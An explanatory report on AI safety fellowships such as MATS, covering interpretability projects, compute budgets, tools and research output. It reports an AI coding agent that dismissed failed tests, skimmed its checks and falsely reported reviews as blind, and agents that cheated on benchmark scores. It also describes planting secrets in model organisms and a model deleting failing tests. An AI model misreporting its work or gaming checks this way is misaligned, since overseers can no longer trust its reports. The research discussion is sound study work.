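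The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that scholars rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average. This average combines ratings of very different mentors, so it doesn't show which mentoring style is best.

### Should MATS teach more theory?

In 2023 a software engineer with an interest in the philosophy of science argued in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* that mentoring was not enough. The letter called for many more seminars on scientific method, research strategy and the philosophy of science.

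The writer thought that independent researchers in AI safety needed good research methods more than most scientists, because the field had no settled theories and its questions touched on ethics. Researchers at large labs could correct some of their mistakes by repeating experiments, which independent researchers usually couldn't afford to do. University students learn good methods from their supervisors over several years, if their supervisors have them, but MATS scholars have only a few months. The writer found just two relevant items in the previous cohort's seminar programme, a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

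A reader objected that the letter undervalued engineering, arguing that software engineers have to think concretely and can run experiments so quickly that it is harder for them to stay wrong. The writer replied that learning from other people's mistakes is more efficient than learning from one's own.

The organisers replied that they already taught much of this. They wanted scholars to learn the field broadly, investigate one question in depth and learn to break large problems down in original ways. The winter 2022-23 cohort had attended several workshops on research strategy, and dedicated staff had discussed it with scholars individually. The organisers planned more workshops but declined to add the ethics material the letter suggested, because they thought most scholars would gain more from studying what their own project required. The letter's writer accepted that MATS was already doing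 most of what the letter asked for, though outsiders couldn't have known this.

The letter's claim about experiments is weak for interpretability, because scholars can test ideas on open-weight models in minutes. But the writer was right to be concerned about relying on mentors to teach good method. Running fast experiments doesn't teach a scholar to compare a steering vector with a random one, and a scholar whose mentor never asks for that comparison may not learn to make it. A short seminar on controls would reduce this risk, take little time, and probably be more useful to most interpretability scholars than a general course in philosophy.

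MATS later replaced its general course on AI safety with discussions of AI strategy. This partly met the request in the letter for more on strategy, but didn't address the one for training in scientific method.

The writer also doubted that manual interpretability was still worth doing, except to test particular theories, and thought researchers should automate interpretability. By 2025 Nanda was recommending automated interpretability to newcomers as one of the most promising new directions, though he never gave up manual work.

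### What coding agents have changed

In September 2025 Nanda wrote that his scholars of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier. He attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. This is one mentor's impression, and his selection of scholars may also have improved. Average mentor ratings across MATS were flat.

The Team Shard scholar used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all coding in early 2026. It wrote working code very quickly but handled evidence unreliably. When a test failed in two of four attempts, the agent might dismiss the failures as noise. When asked to check a large set of responses, it often looked at fewer than 10% of them.

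The scholar also asked the agent to set up blind reviews, in which a second agent had to work out what behaviour a dataset showed. The first agent often put the behaviour's name in the filename, then reported that the review had been blind. The same mistake in the happiness exercise would make the blind rating worthless, and someone who read only the agent's report would not know about it.

The scholar settled on running two main experiments at once. They had tried four, but couldn't keep track of them all, and each had a serious logical flaw. Renting more GPUs for less time also helped. Using 32 GPUs for half an hour takes the same 16 GPU-hours as using two for eight hours, but the scholar could see the results before lunch and try something else that afternoon.

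Later in 2026, two studies examined how much research AI agents could do with little or no human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single GPU and used the score to choose what to do next.

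For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would get (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them got zero overall.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and were asked to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

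Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. The agents given human ideas could also abandon them, and all the agents had read the same literature. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

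In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder kind of problem, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but couldn't make substantial progress on the questions.

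Two papers are a very small sample, but the contrast with the first study fits Nanda's account of research skill. The agents did well where they could get a score every half hour, and badly where somebody had to judge whether an experiment answered an interesting question. If this holds, scholars who are only good at running other people's well-defined experiments will become less useful. Raising the score on an established benchmark also looks like a poor choice of project, since an agent can do it and Chen and colleagues estimate that running one costs about $4 an hour.

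Juniors may still need to learn to code, since the Team Shard scholar had to understand the experiments to spot Claude Code's mistakes. They also can't assume that research taste will stay scarce, because agents may improve at open-ended work within a few cohorts. The finding that human ideas gave the agents no advantage is already mildly bad news for people who mainly contribute by suggesting directions. Still, people chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks and decided what counted as cheating. Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, which suggests that juniors can still do this kind of project.

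Neither study involved training anyone, so neither can show whether scholars learn more or less when an agent writes their code. An agent could now build the happiness vector in a few minutes. A scholar who spends the time saved on designing the controls and reading the responses will probably learn more than one who does everything by hand, but one who accepts the agent's report without checking it may learn very little.

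## Which projects are possible without a large lab?

To study a model's internals without a lab job, a scholar needs a model they can download, hardware to run it, software for reading its activations and a question they can answer in a few months. The model and software are usually free, and the hardware costs less than the scholar's stipend unless the model is very large, so finding a good question is often the hardest part.

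### What a compute budget buys

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. Researchers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so

memory for the parameters (in GB) ≈ 2 × number of parameters (in billions).

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB. A common type of rented GPU has 80 GB.

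The table shows what a scholar could rent with the $16,000 a month that MATS allows on technical tracks. Rental prices vary by supplier and can change within months, so the table uses a round price of $4 an hour for an 80 GB GPU. At $2 an hour, the figures in the last column would double.

| Parameters | Memory for parameters | 80 GB GPUs | Hours of use for $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 small) | 0.25 GB | 1 | 4,000 |
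| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4,000 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 | 4,000 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 32 | 125 |

(The trillion-parameter model would just fit on 25 GPUs, with no room for anything else. The table assumes four machines with eight GPUs each.)

Keeping one GPU running through all 480 working hours of a 12-week programme would cost a scholar $1,920. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs for the same hours would cost $3,840. Even the smaller MATS budget for summer 2026 would have covered three times that amount. A scholar whose experiments only run a model of this size is likely to run out of time before money. With a trillion-parameter model, a month's budget lasts about three working weeks.

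Some experiments need much more memory than the table allows for. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers at every layer. Saving the numbers from every layer takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 13 GB for a 10,000-token response. Saving a single layer would take only 160 MB, so it helps to choose which layers to study before running the experiment.

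Training takes more memory. Updating all of a model's parameters with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store gradients (which give the direction of each change) and running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 GB instead of 16. Scholars can often avoid this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones, a technique called LoRA.

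One reader of Neel Nanda's guide for newcomers agreed with him that people with little machine-learning experience should avoid steps that need a lot of compute. Mistakes in those steps waste more compute, and long runs leave time for fewer experiments in a sprint. But the reader added that industry employers value people who can train models across several GPUs, so a scholar who wants an engineering job may have a reason to choose a project that needs more compute.

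In September 2025 Nanda recommended the Qwen3 family as a default, partly because it came in many sizes and each model could run with or without written reasoning. Newer families have since appeared, but both features are still useful. A researcher can debug an experiment on a small model and repeat it on a larger one from the same family, or turn reasoning off to see what difference it makes.

### Tools that scholars don't have to build

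TransformerLens, the library Nanda created, gives common names to the parts of many models. Without it, a beginner would have to find where a model's code computes each activation and write code to intercept it. Model families name and arrange their parts differently, so a scholar who switched models might have to do much of this again.

Joseph Bloom, a former maintainer of TransformerLens, also wrote SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that other people have trained. Nanda mentored him at MATS in winter 2023-24.

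Using an SAE that has already been trained saves a great deal of work. Even for GPT-2 small, the activations from one layer on a billion tokens of text would take about 1.5 TB to store. Anyone training an SAE on that much text has to compute all of them, and may have to train several SAEs to get one that works well. Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 2 models and released hundreds of SAEs in 2024 as Gemma Scope. Arthur Conmy, who had joined DeepMind after MATS, was a co-author. A scholar can download one of these SAEs and start by studying the features it has learned.

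Researchers can also use Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, without downloading anything. For each item in an SAE's dictionary, it shows the texts that activate the item most and often a label written by a language model. Someone investigating a strange response can look through the active items in a browser before writing any code. The labels are only guesses, though. An item labelled "weddings" may also respond to funerals, and someone who looks only at its ten strongest examples could miss this.

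Academic researchers can study the largest open-weight models through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University that runs large models on shared hardware. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change, sends it to the service and gets back the results. Researchers don't need to rent dozens of GPUs, but they can use only the models the service hosts and have to share them with other users.

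Free tools also influence which questions people ask. Once DeepMind had released hundreds of SAEs, trying one on a new task took little work, and Nanda later complained that too many papers had little more motivation than that. The SAEs also made Gemma 2 attractive to study, even for questions that a different model would have suited better.

### Finding a circuit in a small model

The traditional beginner's project is to explain how a small model does one narrow task. GPT-2 small, for example, tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" tends to switch the completion to "John".

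The scholar first needs a number to explain, such as how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John". Suppose this score is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the changed one. The scholar then uses activation patching, copying one attention head's activations from the original run into the changed run, and calculates

share restored = (patched score − changed score) / (original score − changed score).

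If the patched score is −1.5, patching the head has restored (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or a quarter, of the difference. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing every head on 100 pairs of sentences takes 14,400 runs. One GPU can do this in minutes because the model is so small.

The scholar then looks at what the important heads attend to and proposes a role for each. To test the proposed circuit, they replace all activations outside it with activations from unrelated sentences. If the model still chooses the right name, the circuit may be enough to explain the task. The shares for individual heads rarely add up to the whole, because another head may take over when one stops working. The scholar should also search for sentences on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, since published circuits have failed this test.

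These projects teach the basic techniques well, but a complete account of how GPT-2 small predicts a name is unlikely to help anyone make a current model safer. Building attribution graphs is one way to move towards more useful questions. These graphs trace how learned features influence one another and the model's answer on a particular prompt. In 2025 Nanda thought researchers had not exhausted this approach. That May, Anthropic released software for making the graphs on open-weight models. Participants in its fellows programme built the software with Decode Research.

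### Testing a method against something simpler

Scholars in Conmy's stream at MATS compare interpretability techniques with baselines, sometimes on benchmarks they have created. A baseline is a simpler method that a new one should beat. For example, a scholar testing whether an SAE helps to detect harmful requests might also ask the model directly, train a linear probe, and have a second language model read each request.

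The scholar should train all the methods on the same examples, then test them on requests of a different kind, such as jailbreaks that none of the methods saw in training, because a method can do well on familiar examples by relying on their wording. The comparison should also include cost, since a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, whereas a second model has to process all the text.

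A probe can score well in testing and still be useless as a detector. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. A scholar who tested the probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests could easily miss this problem.

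In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated, and designing a new method only when these fail. Past attempts to use SAE-style maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

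This kind of project suits a scholar with only a few months, because the comparison is worth publishing whichever method wins. If the SAE loses to a linear probe, other researchers can avoid spending time on the same approach. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results. But the comparison is informative only if the baseline is strong, and a scholar who has spent ten weeks on a new method may be tempted to rush the baseline.

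### Building a model with a known secret

Lie detectors are hard to test because researchers often don't know when a model is lying. They can avoid this problem by making a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait.

The scholar chooses a trait, such as secretly promoting one brand of shoes, and creates training data for it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that treat some claim as true, and the scholar trains the target model on them. The scholar then checks that the model has acquired the trait and otherwise behaves normally. An investigator who doesn't know the trait uses interpretability methods to look for it, and the scholar compares their guesses with the actual trait. It helps to give a second investigator only the model's ordinary responses. If both identify the trait equally quickly, the interpretability methods didn't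 help.

Researchers can do all of this on one GPU by using LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters. If each training run takes ten hours and the GPU costs $4 an hour, training 20 versions of the model would cost $800. Beginners don't have to train anything, because they can use model organisms that other researchers have released. Nanda recommends those from Cywinski and colleagues for a first project.

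A weakness of model organisms is that a researcher planted the secret, usually with brief training on one subject. A secret planted this way may leave a stronger and simpler trace than a trait that emerged gradually while a company trained a model on many things. Methods that succeed on a model organism therefore still need harder tests, though those that fail probably have little chance with a more natural secret. A scholar can make the test somewhat harder by mixing the relevant training documents with a lot of ordinary text, or by training the model to deny the trait when asked.

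### Explaining odd behaviour

Open-weight models also do strange things that nobody deliberately trained into them. For example, models trained narrowly to write insecure code started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Nanda's scholars have studied why it happens. Scholars in his current stream can also investigate why a model took a seemingly alarming action.

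Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. It might have judged that the test was wrong, misunderstood the instructions, or learned in training that passing tests mattered more than correct code. The scholar first has to reproduce the behaviour reliably, because studying something that happens once in 500 attempts takes a very large number of runs. If it happens in 40% of attempts, they can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Telling the model that all the tests are correct should greatly reduce the deletions if it had judged the test wrong, but have less effect if it was only trying to get a pass.

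Prompting alone may answer the question. If it doesn't, the scholar can train a probe on cases where the model clearly believes a test is wrong, then apply it just before the model deletes a test. The scholar can also use steering or patching to check whether changing the information the probe detects changes what the model does. The explanation should also predict something new, such as which of two unfamiliar tests the model will delete more often.

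Nanda calls this research "model biology", the study of models' high-level properties. It requires more judgement than finding a circuit, because the scholar has to decide which behaviours are worth explaining and when an explanation is good enough. An alarming transcript may turn out to have a dull cause, such as ambiguous instructions. Finding that cause is still useful, because someone might otherwise cite the transcript as evidence that the model is dangerous.

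### Analysing written reasoning

Most leading models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a scholar can experiment on this text. They stop the model before a particular sentence, have it write a different one and let it finish. They repeat this many times and compare the answers with those the model gives after the original sentence.

If 80 of 100 continuations from the original sentence reach the answer 12, compared with 35 of 100 when the model has to replace it with a sentence that has a different meaning, the original sentence seems to raise the chance of that answer by 45 percentage points. Random variation would typically shift this difference by about 6 points, so the effect is almost certainly real, whereas a 5-point difference would be weak evidence of an effect. If the reasoning has 50 sentences and each sample averages 1,000 tokens, testing every sentence with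 100 samples takes 5 million tokens.

Open-weight models are especially useful here, because companies often show users only a summary of a private model's reasoning. But the experiment measures how the reasoning text affects the answer, not whether the text accurately describes what happens inside the model. A model could settle on an answer early and then write a plausible argument that also keeps the answer from changing.

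Research on reasoning models often falls outside Nanda's working definition of mechanistic interpretability, since it need not involve studying the model's internals. His stream accepts it anyway because it can answer some of the same questions. He thinks reasoning models require researchers to rethink many existing techniques, and in 2025 he considered the subject neglected. Techniques designed to explain the next token are hard to apply to an answer that depends on thousands of earlier tokens.

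### What outsiders still cannot do

Outsiders, including most of the labs' own fellows, cannot patch an attention head or train a probe on a private model, because a public API does not expose the model's activations.

Training data is also difficult to get. Most companies that release a model's parameters don't release the text they trained it on, so a researcher who finds an unusual behaviour can rarely trace it to particular documents. Exceptions include EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose developers published the data and many versions saved during training, so researchers can see when in training a circuit appeared. These models are much weaker than the best open-weight ones, and some of the most interesting behaviour may not occur in them.

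A scholar who wants to change how a model learns from the start has to train it themselves. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours a month, a MATS scholar would need about 30 years to match that. Scholars can train toy models or adjust existing models, but they cannot repeat a company's training with one change to see whether a worrying trait disappears.

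Whether findings on open-weight models carry over to other models depends partly on how different the models are. Methods that worked on toy models have often disappointed researchers on real ones. Astral Codex Ten describes how an SAE-style method found an apparent "God" feature in a tiny model with 512 neurons, which encouraged people to scale the method up. On real language models, features with such labels sometimes responded to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

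Preliminary results from one researcher suggest that a scholar can learn something about much larger open-weight models by studying one that fits on a single GPU. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied individual neurons in Qwen3-32B and reported similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He also found that dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were roughly similar to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some.

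The available evidence for private models is mostly about methods. Nanda reports that scholars' work on removing refusals from open-weight models inspired projects at several leading labs. He also says that his scholars published the first paper on transcoders, a relative of SAEs, nine months before Anthropic's well-known papers on them. So labs find at least some outside methods worth using. A lab could still find that a particular head, direction or circuit has no counterpart in its own models, and outsiders would only know if the lab published the result.

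A scholar can do a weaker check through an API. If an explanation of an open-weight model predicts that adding a certain phrase will make it stop refusing, they can test whether a private model reacts the same way. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the explanation applies to both, because two models can behave alike for different reasons. Repeating the internal experiment on three or four unrelated open-weight model families is probably a better use of time.

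### Why the recommended topics changed

Nanda was once excited by the attempt to reverse engineer models completely, but now thinks it is basically doomed. He thinks some high-level structure that people can understand drives a model's important actions, alongside a very long tail of increasingly obscure rules of thumb. Each new rule takes more work to find and explains less of what the model does.

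For many practical purposes, researchers can ignore the tail. If they want to know why a model refuses a request, a direction that accounts for most refusals may be enough. But a guarantee that the model will never deceive anyone has to cover the tail too, because a rule that applies to one request in a million might make the model deceive someone. Nanda accepts this and has given up on such guarantees.

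His team at Google DeepMind now starts from a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making very advanced AI go well, and chooses a proxy task that measures progress towards it. For example, if the North Star is detecting deception, the proxy task could be finding the secret in a model organism, where researchers can check the answer. The team says it works this way mainly because it is easy to do research that makes no real progress, and because most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments, long reasoning and models acting as agents.

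The team still says that exploratory research can be very effective, but that it can also lead people into rabbit holes. It therefore recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check whether the researcher has learned anything. For example, a scholar might spend two weeks exploring how a model represents its user's mood, then test whether the findings help predict when the model will flatter the user.

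Nanda makes a similar case against small refinements of SAEs. He thinks they made some sense when SAEs looked as if they might transform the field and each paper taught researchers something new, but that this is no longer true. He still encourages scholars to use SAEs when they don't know what they are looking for, and to try substantially different ways of breaking a model down.

Leo Gao, who then worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers have made plenty of progress in finding circuits that are simpler and match the model's behaviour more rigorously. This includes his own team's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models with very few connections between their parts so that their circuits are easier to follow. He also thinks that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out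 what a model is doing, just as programmers can understand a program more easily by stepping through its code than by guessing from its output.

One critic replied that Gao was describing the benefits of something that was probably impossible. That would be a fair objection if Gao had argued only from the benefits of full understanding, but Gao also points to progress. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether finding simple circuits in specially trained models is a step towards understanding ordinary ones. If it is, Nanda may have given up too early.

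A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could hardly have explained in advance how mechanics would change the world, and he would have done worse if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a good reason for some people to pursue understanding for its own sake, but it is less helpful for deciding which of them to fund, since researchers with fruitless ideas can make the same argument.

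Cammarata's findings challenge Nanda's picture more directly. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were hard to interpret because models packed unrelated concepts into the same ones, an idea known as superposition. Cammarata, who had helped to propose it, now thinks they mostly misread the evidence. He treats the positive and negative directions of each neuron as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

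One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list might think the neuron responds to unrelated things. He also thinks neurons get easier to explain as more of them are understood, because each one a researcher understands limits what its neighbours could be doing. If so, understanding a whole network could be easier than finding deception among many parts that nobody understands.

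In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this an important contribution but thinks some people were too enthusiastic. He warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because they measure different things. He also quotes an observer who noticed that much of the wildest praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists, including Gao, thought the work was fine.

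Another problem with reading the 90% as a measure of understanding is that labelling neurons does not explain how thousands of them together produce a decision. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need. But if others confirm his estimates, the long tail may be more manageable than Nanda thought.

The programmes still offer ambitious projects. Lee Sharkey's stream at MATS, for example, includes work on parameter decomposition. His team looks for the shortest accurate description of what a network computes, and reports that its method has identified circuits and computations spread across several attention heads. The team isn't yet confident that it has the right type of description.

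For most scholars, the pragmatic approach seems better for a first project. With a proxy task, a scholar can find out within days that an idea isn't working, while someone trying to explain a whole model may not know after 12 weeks whether they have made progress. The case for the ambitious approach is stronger for the field as a whole, because a few successes could make up for many failures. It's also stronger for a scholar whose mentor has a definite method to extend, or who already has funding for a longer project.

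### What the programmes advertise

Public project lists give some idea of how mentors have divided their effort among research topics. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Pranjal Garg on 2 December 2026, analyses the projects and mentor streams listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each one with research themes to see which areas the field was training new researchers to work in.

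Interpretability's share of any such count depends on how one counts projects with several themes. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, on detecting signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model before it acts, is labelled "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability".

If a list contained only that project, a second labelled just "interpretability" and a third labelled just "governance", interpretability would appear in two of the three projects (67%) but account for two of the five labels (40%). Its share would be 44% if each project counted once and divided its weight equally among its labels. All three figures are correct, so comparisons between years or programmes are only meaningful if they use the same method.

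The entries also differ greatly in size. A MATS stream with two full-time scholars provides nearly twice as many hours of work as a four-person SPAR team working ten hours a week each. MATS's megastream covers AI control, scalable oversight, model internals, model welfare and several other subjects in a single listing, so it would be misleading either to count it as one interpretability stream or to leave it out. Nanda's stream is hard to count for a different reason, because his scholars may spend the whole programme reading chains of thought without examining activations.

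Advertised projects aren't necessarily the ones people do. Many of the megastream's pitches probably don't continue past the trial week. Applicants can use a list to see which subjects mentors want help with, but a mentor with a large interpretability project may find nobody suitable, and one with a one-line description may take on six scholars.

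## What research have scholars produced?

Since late 2021, MATS scholars have helped produce more than 220 research papers on interpretability, governance, security and other subjects. Other programmes have also produced papers. A team at LASR Labs, for example, described a basic flaw in sparse autoencoders.

### How many papers?

In 2026 MATS counted 631 participants, more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. That h-index means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each, and none of the others has more than 59. The average is about 86 citations per paper, but the median paper has at most 59, so a minority of heavily cited papers pulls the average up. (Another MATS page gives 215 papers and 17,000 citations, probably because someone updated it earlier.)

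*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed 446 scholars, more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. Since then, the number of papers has risen by nearly half and citations have more than doubled. New papers have had little time to be cited, so most of the added citations probably went to older ones. Citation counts therefore partly reflect a paper's age and the growth of the field.

MATS counts papers that scholars co-authored, however many other people worked on them. One paper it features, on language models' tendency to agree with their users, has 19 authors, and MATS lists only one of them, Meg Tong, as a scholar. That paper counts the same as one that two scholars wrote with their mentor.

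Figures for individual scholars better show what is typical. In its analysis of applications, MATS counted how many scholars from recent rounds had at least one publication, listing each scholar once, under the last stage they took part in.

| Round | Published, main programme only | Median publications | Published, with extension | Median publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 |
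| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 1 | 31 of 33 (94%) | 3 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 2 | 37 of 46 (80%) | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 0 | 47 of 75 (63%) | 1 |
| Winter 2025-26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | 0 | – | – |

The last row is low mainly because those scholars had only about six months to publish. Across the other four rounds, 75% of scholars with an extension had published, compared with 59% of those without. Scholars with promising projects were more likely to apply for an extension and get it, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra time alone. Some publications may also come from work scholars did after leaving.

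Neel Nanda reported higher figures in August 2025. He said that over three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. Many of the MATS papers had not yet finished peer review, so these figures don't show that conferences rejected half of them.

Nanda was inconsistent about how many of his scholars publish. In one announcement, he variously wrote that "the typical scholar", "almost all" recent scholars and "all recent scholars" had a co-first-author paper at a leading conference, meaning that they shared first place in the list of authors. Even by the weakest of these claims, the record is impressive. But it may partly reflect how Nanda runs the programme, since he builds it around writing a paper and chooses scholars after watching them do research for two weeks.

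When the Anthropic Fellows Program began, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper within six months. In its call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. However, the listing at the University of Chicago gives the same figure for only "one of our earlier cohorts". By autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 200 people had taken part and over 65% had published work from their fellowship.

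The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean fellows have become less productive. The programme has grown quickly, so many of the 200 finished recently. Anthropic also now counts published work, and its examples include software for tracing circuits as well as papers.

### Tracing a circuit through the neurons

Each transformer layer consists mainly of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Researchers often struggled to trace circuits through the MLPs because a single SAE feature usually combines very many neurons.

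Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with an imitation that is easier to read. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its features active at a time. An SAE learns to reproduce a set of activations, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce a calculation. Its training minimises

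‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of feature activations).

The first term penalises a poor imitation, the second penalises using too many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a researcher using SAEs finds that, in one text, a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. They still don't know whether English surnames would do the same in another text. With transcoders, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is

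contribution = activation of the earlier feature × connection between the two features.

The connection depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. If the connection is 0.5 and the surname feature has an activation of 4, the feature contributes 2. In a text with no Polish surnames, the feature contributes nothing, but the researcher can still read the connection from the weights and compare it with the one for English surnames.

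Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. They mixed 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and tried to interpret each one without knowing where it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference small enough to be chance. Transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at staying accurate with few active features. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which they acknowledge may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

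They also tried to work out what a feature responded to without reading the texts that activated it. One feature's connections led back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it detected semicolons in citations such as "(Smith, 1998; Jones, 2004)", then read the texts and found they were right. This is a much harder test than reading the texts first, because a researcher who has already read them can easily find a circuit that fits what they believe.

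Dunefsky and colleagues had more mixed results on a known circuit. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a year later than 1737, and earlier researchers had traced this partly to neurons in one MLP. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the behaviour, whereas it took many more neurons to do equally well. However, performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature on their list was added, and the transcoder never fully matched the original model.

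The method also treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another. Dunefsky and colleagues say that they had only a few case studies and that more systematic tests would strengthen their results.

*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* appeared as a poster at NeurIPS in 2024. Anthropic's researchers have since adopted transcoders, as have people outside language modelling. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, applies them to models of individual cells. The later work is good evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't confirm the circuits that Dunefsky and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

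### Features with holes in them

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that an SAE feature can look easy to interpret and still miss obvious cases. The paper uses spelling as its test because researchers always know the right answer. Its acknowledgements state that the work was done at LASR Labs.

One of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 has a feature that responds to most words beginning with S, but not to "short". Another feature responds to "short" and also carries the information that the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

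Absorption happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features. In the researchers' toy example, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. An easy-to-read SAE would activate an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features per input for the two concepts. With absorption, the general feature is off whenever the specific one is active, so the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, while the SAE reproduces the activations just as well.

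When the concepts in the toy example occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The holes appeared when the researchers made one concept depend on another. They also proved mathematically that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss in this situation.

They then checked whether the "short" feature affected Gemma's choice of first letter. The feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main S feature does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the part of the feature that points in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

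Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released and in some of their own, trained on two other model families. It occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. No SAE feature identified first letters as well as a simple linear probe did.

The researchers could detect absorption only in roughly the first two-thirds of Gemma's layers, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by the later layers. They also counted only cases where a single feature had clearly taken over, so they think their figures are too low. The proof applies to any concepts arranged in this way, but first letters are an unusually tidy example.

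For AI safety, the most worrying case would be a feature that appears to detect deception but fails to activate on one type of it because a more specific feature has absorbed that type.

Absorption helps explain why SAEs later worked less well as detectors than people had hoped. Nanda's scholars also investigated fundamental problems with SAEs, and in August 2025 he said that follow-up work had mostly fixed those problems.

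### Does the model recognise this name?

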